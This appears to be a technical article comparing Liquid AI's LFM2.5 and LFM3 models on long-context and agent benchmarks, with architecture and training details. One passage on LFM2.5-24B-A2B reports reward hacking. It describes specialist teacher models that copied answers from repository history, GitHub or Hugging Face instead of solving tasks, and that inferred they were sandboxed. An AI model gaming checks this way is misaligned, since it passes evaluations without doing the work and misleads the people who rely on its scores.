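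These results contradict Liquid AI's advice. The company recommends LFM2.5-2.6B for "long-context workflows" on the model card, and in its developer documentation it promotes the 128K window for tool records and multi-step work.

Some users had noticed problems in longer sessions before Liquid AI published these scores. The commenter whose file the model overwrote said on Liquid AI's Hugging Face article that about 64K tokens should still be usable. Another user wrote on the company's Hugging Face page that about half of their tool calls ended with stray call markers. After five or more rounds of calls, the model sometimes requested another tool instead of giving its final answer, even when no tools were available.

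These are anecdotes, and a fault in the chat template or the harness could cause the same symptoms.

### Why the long window doesn't work

The hybrid design itself is probably not the cause. LFM3-1.7B scored 52.83 on AA-LCR with only six layers that can attend to the whole text, while LFM2.5-2.6B has eight.

The training is the more likely cause, even though Liquid AI included a 128K phase and a specialist teacher for long context. Distillation may have failed to transfer that teacher's skill, or later training on mostly shorter texts may have damaged the base model's long-context ability.

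Researchers could narrow this down by running RULER's simpler retrieval tasks on the base checkpoint. A good score would point to post-training, while a bad one would point to the 128K phase or the position settings. They would also need to test both checkpoints at 8K, 16K, 32K and 64K tokens to find where performance starts to fall.

LLMBase gives the related LFM2.5-8B-A1B a score of 0.0% on long-context reasoning, but this doesn't settle the question. Artificial Analysis lists the model with a 33K context window instead of the official 128K. Most of the test documents would not fit into 33K tokens, so the zero may reflect that limit.

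Until someone publishes scores for shorter texts, developers should treat the 128K window as the most text the software accepts and test their own tasks at the lengths they need. An agent can start a new conversation for each task, keep only the useful part of each tool result, and search long documents in pieces. This also keeps the KV cache small.

### Agent tests that were new in October

The October table includes four agent tests that Liquid AI had not used in August. In WebArena-Verified, the agent completes tasks on websites through a browser. AutomationBench covers long tasks in business apps, and EnterpriseOps-Gym also covers business operations. LiveClaw's name suggests tasks in the style of OpenClaw.

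The table also includes Liquid AI's scores for LFM2.5-24B-A2B, a much larger model released two weeks before LFM3-1.7B. Liquid AI labels LFM3-1.7B's AutomationBench score "public" but not the larger model's, so the two scores may be from different sets of tasks.

| Test | LFM2.5-2.6B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | LFM3-1.7B | LFM2.5-24B-A2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveClaw | 14.70 | 20.36 | 19.94 | 35.77 | 45.60 | 48.09 |
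| WebArena-Verified | 3.02 | 17.06 | 21.92 | 28.94 | 38.42 | 26.75 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 7.94 | 9.86 | 25.96 | 28.97 | 28.20 | Not reported |
| AutomationBench | 0.94 | 1.92 | 8.67 | 15.10 | 41.29 | 27.69 |

LFM2.5-2.6B was last on all four, behind MiniCPM5-2B as well. It was third of the six models in Liquid AI's October table on Claw-Eval and BrowseComp+, the two agent tests repeated from August.

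LFM2.5-2.6B's scores barely changed on the repeated tests, so there is no sign that Liquid AI handicapped it in October. The company chose that month's tests to present the model's successor, LFM3-1.7B, which would look better beside a weak predecessor.

The October table also supports the company's warning against using the model for agentic coding. LFM2.5-2.6B repaired 18% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 41.2% for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.5% for Gemma 4 E4B. LFM2.5-2.6B and Gemma 4 E4B both scored 0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work.

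### Did the skill carry over?

The October results suggest that training in several harnesses prepared LFM2.5-2.6B for only a narrow range of tasks. The model does reasonably well at searching inside OpenClaw and on Claw-Eval's office tasks, which resemble its training. It rarely completes tasks in a browser or in business software.

These tests differ in more than the harness. The kind of task also changes, and web pages and business records can quickly fill a context window. LFM2.5-2.6B is bad with long texts, while the Qwen models handle them well and scored much higher on WebArena-Verified. To isolate the effect of the harness, a tester would have to run the same tasks, such as the BrowseComp+ questions, in both OpenClaw and a harness that Liquid AI never used in training.

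The LiveClaw result makes the harness a less convincing explanation for the model's poor performance. If LiveClaw does run in OpenClaw or something similar, LFM2.5-2.6B did badly in a familiar setting, so the difficulty must come from the tasks.

Training in known harnesses doesn't have to produce such a narrow agent. Liquid AI trained LFM2.5-24B-A2B in OpenClaw, Hermes Agent, Pi and OpenCode, and that model did well on LiveClaw and AutomationBench. Size can't be the whole explanation either, because LFM3-1.7B is smaller than LFM2.5-2.6B and scored even higher on AutomationBench.

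In both October releases, Liquid AI's models did unusually well on AutomationBench. LFM3-1.7B scored almost three times as high as Qwen3.5-9B, and LFM2.5-24B-A2B scored more than three times as high as the next-best model in its table, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But on MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use, LFM3-1.7B was ten points behind Qwen3.5-9B. This uneven advantage suggests that Liquid AI added training tasks similar to AutomationBench's after August. LFM3-1.7B may therefore be a better agent in business apps without being equally good at unfamiliar work.

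### LFM2.5-24B-A2B, the last of the family

Liquid AI released LFM2.5-24B-A2B on 13 October as the largest and final LFM2.5 model. It is a mixture of experts with 24 billion parameters, about 2 billion of which are active for each token. On an M5 Max, it decodes 184 tokens per second, compared with 220 for LFM2.5-2.6B. But its parameters need about 12 GB of memory at 4 bits, so it suits a good laptop rather than a phone.

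Liquid AI trained the successor in nearly the same sequence as LFM2.5-2.6B but split distillation into two stages, one for ordinary skills and one for agentic skills. Agent runs are much longer than most other answers, so a separate stage lets Liquid AI choose different settings for them. It has not published a comparison of two-stage and single-stage distillation.

It also reports that some specialist teachers learned during training to look up the answer in a code repository's history or on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face instead of solving the task. The model also inferred that it was in a sandbox. Liquid AI suggests that similar patterns in the training data might explain this behaviour.

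An outcome-based reward can encourage this kind of cheating, because a copied answer passes the same checks as a real solution. Liquid AI closed the gaps in its sandboxes and says all its published scores for the 24B model come from sealed test environments.

### What LFM3 changed in the network

LFM3-1.7B has 1.73 billion parameters, about 36% fewer than LFM2.5-2.6B. To design it, Liquid AI repeated its hardware-in-the-loop search on 14 combinations of device and software, including a Raspberry Pi 5, graphics processors and Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU. The earlier search used one phone and one laptop.

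| | LFM2.5-2.6B | LFM3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 30 | 24 |
| Short convolutions | 22 | 13 |
| Sliding-window attention | None | 5, each covering 256 tokens |
| Attention over the whole text | 8 | 6 |
| Convolution kernel | 3 tokens | 7 tokens |
| Context window | 128K | 256K |

The larger kernel lets each convolution use the current token and the six before it. Without full attention, information can now travel much further than the 44 tokens possible in LFM2.5-2.6B:

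```
13 convolutions × 6 tokens          =    78
5 sliding-window layers × 255       = 1,275
total                               = 1,353 tokens
```

The sliding-window layers' memory use and computation per token stop growing once their 256-token window is full. Liquid AI tested and rejected such layers in 2025, but it now reports that they gave the best balance of quality and speed among the replacements it tried. This suggests that the earlier result depended on the devices and tasks used in the 2025 search.

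If LFM3 stores keys and values of the same size as LFM2's, six full-attention layers need 12 KiB per token instead of 16 KiB. The cache for 128K tokens would then shrink from 2 GiB to 1.5 GiB, plus a small fixed amount for the sliding windows.

Liquid AI says that, per parameter, LFM3-1.7B is as fast as LFM2-1.2B on short prompts and about 25% faster with 8K tokens in context. Because LFM3-1.7B is about 1.48 times as large, its actual speed would be about 68% of LFM2-1.2B's on short prompts and 85% at 8K tokens.

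### Gated heads and positions

Attention normally gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1. A head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, therefore has to bring in something even when no earlier token is relevant. LFM3 multiplies each head's output by a gate:

```
output = sigmoid(g) × head's result
sigmoid(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(-g))
```

The gate passes on 98% of the result if g is 4, but only 2% if g is -4, which almost switches the head off. Liquid AI says the gate can prevent unusually large values inside the network, which make a model harder to compress to 4 bits. LFM3 also rescales the numbers at the start and end of each block to keep them in a stable range.

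LFM3 changes how full-attention layers track position, which may help with long texts. LFM2.5-2.6B applies RoPE to every pair of numbers in its queries and keys, so in texts longer than the training examples, the slowest pairs rotate to angles the model didn't see in training. LFM3 rotates only the faster half of the pairs, which complete many turns even in short texts and so don't reach new angles in longer ones. The slower half stays fixed, so those pairs can match on content at any distance. Liquid AI has not published a test of this change alone.

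### New training, with less computation

Liquid AI trained the LFM3-1.7B base model on 22 trillion tokens. By the rule used earlier, this took less than half as much computation as LFM2.5-2.6B's 34 trillion:

```
6 × 1.73 × 10^9 × 22 × 10^12 ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 operations
```

The better scores therefore can't come from more pre-training. The company used more scientific papers, whole code repositories and mathematics than it had for LFM2. For the last 3.5 trillion tokens, it used higher-quality data with more agent runs and tool calls, and it extended the context window to 256K in the same stage.

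Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on 1.75 trillion tokens, 8% as many as in pre-training. Liquid AI then used reinforcement learning on many domains at once, including mathematics, database queries and structured data. For LFM2.5-2.6B, it had started by training a separate specialist for each domain. The new reward penalises long answers, which should shorten the wait on a phone.

Without separate tests of each change, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement comes from the network and how much from the training. Training on structured data could easily account for much of the rise on IFStruct, from 82.18 to 93.72. The long-text scores are harder to attribute because both the position method and the training changed.

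### Should users switch?

LFM3-1.7B beat LFM2.5-2.6B in 28 of the 29 rows in Liquid AI's October table. The older model led only in the share of correct answers on AA-Omniscience, by 1.68 points. The new text model takes up about 1 GB at 4 bits, compared with 1.67 GB for KikoCis's standard copy of LFM2.5-2.6B.

Its average of 49.37 is higher than Qwen3.5-9B's 47.24, but the average counts AA-Omniscience three times, as an index, an accuracy rate and a non-hallucination rate. If we keep only the index, the lead shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0. Qwen3.5-9B remains better at agentic coding, scientific knowledge and long texts.

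On these figures, LFM3-1.7B is the better starting point for a new on-device project. Local Model Watch lists it under the same type of licence as LFM2.5-2.6B, so switching doesn't remove the revenue limit. LFM3-1.7B also needs a version of llama.cpp that supports LFM3. A developer with a working LFM2.5-2.6B agent for short tasks has less reason to hurry, and should run both models on those tasks before switching.
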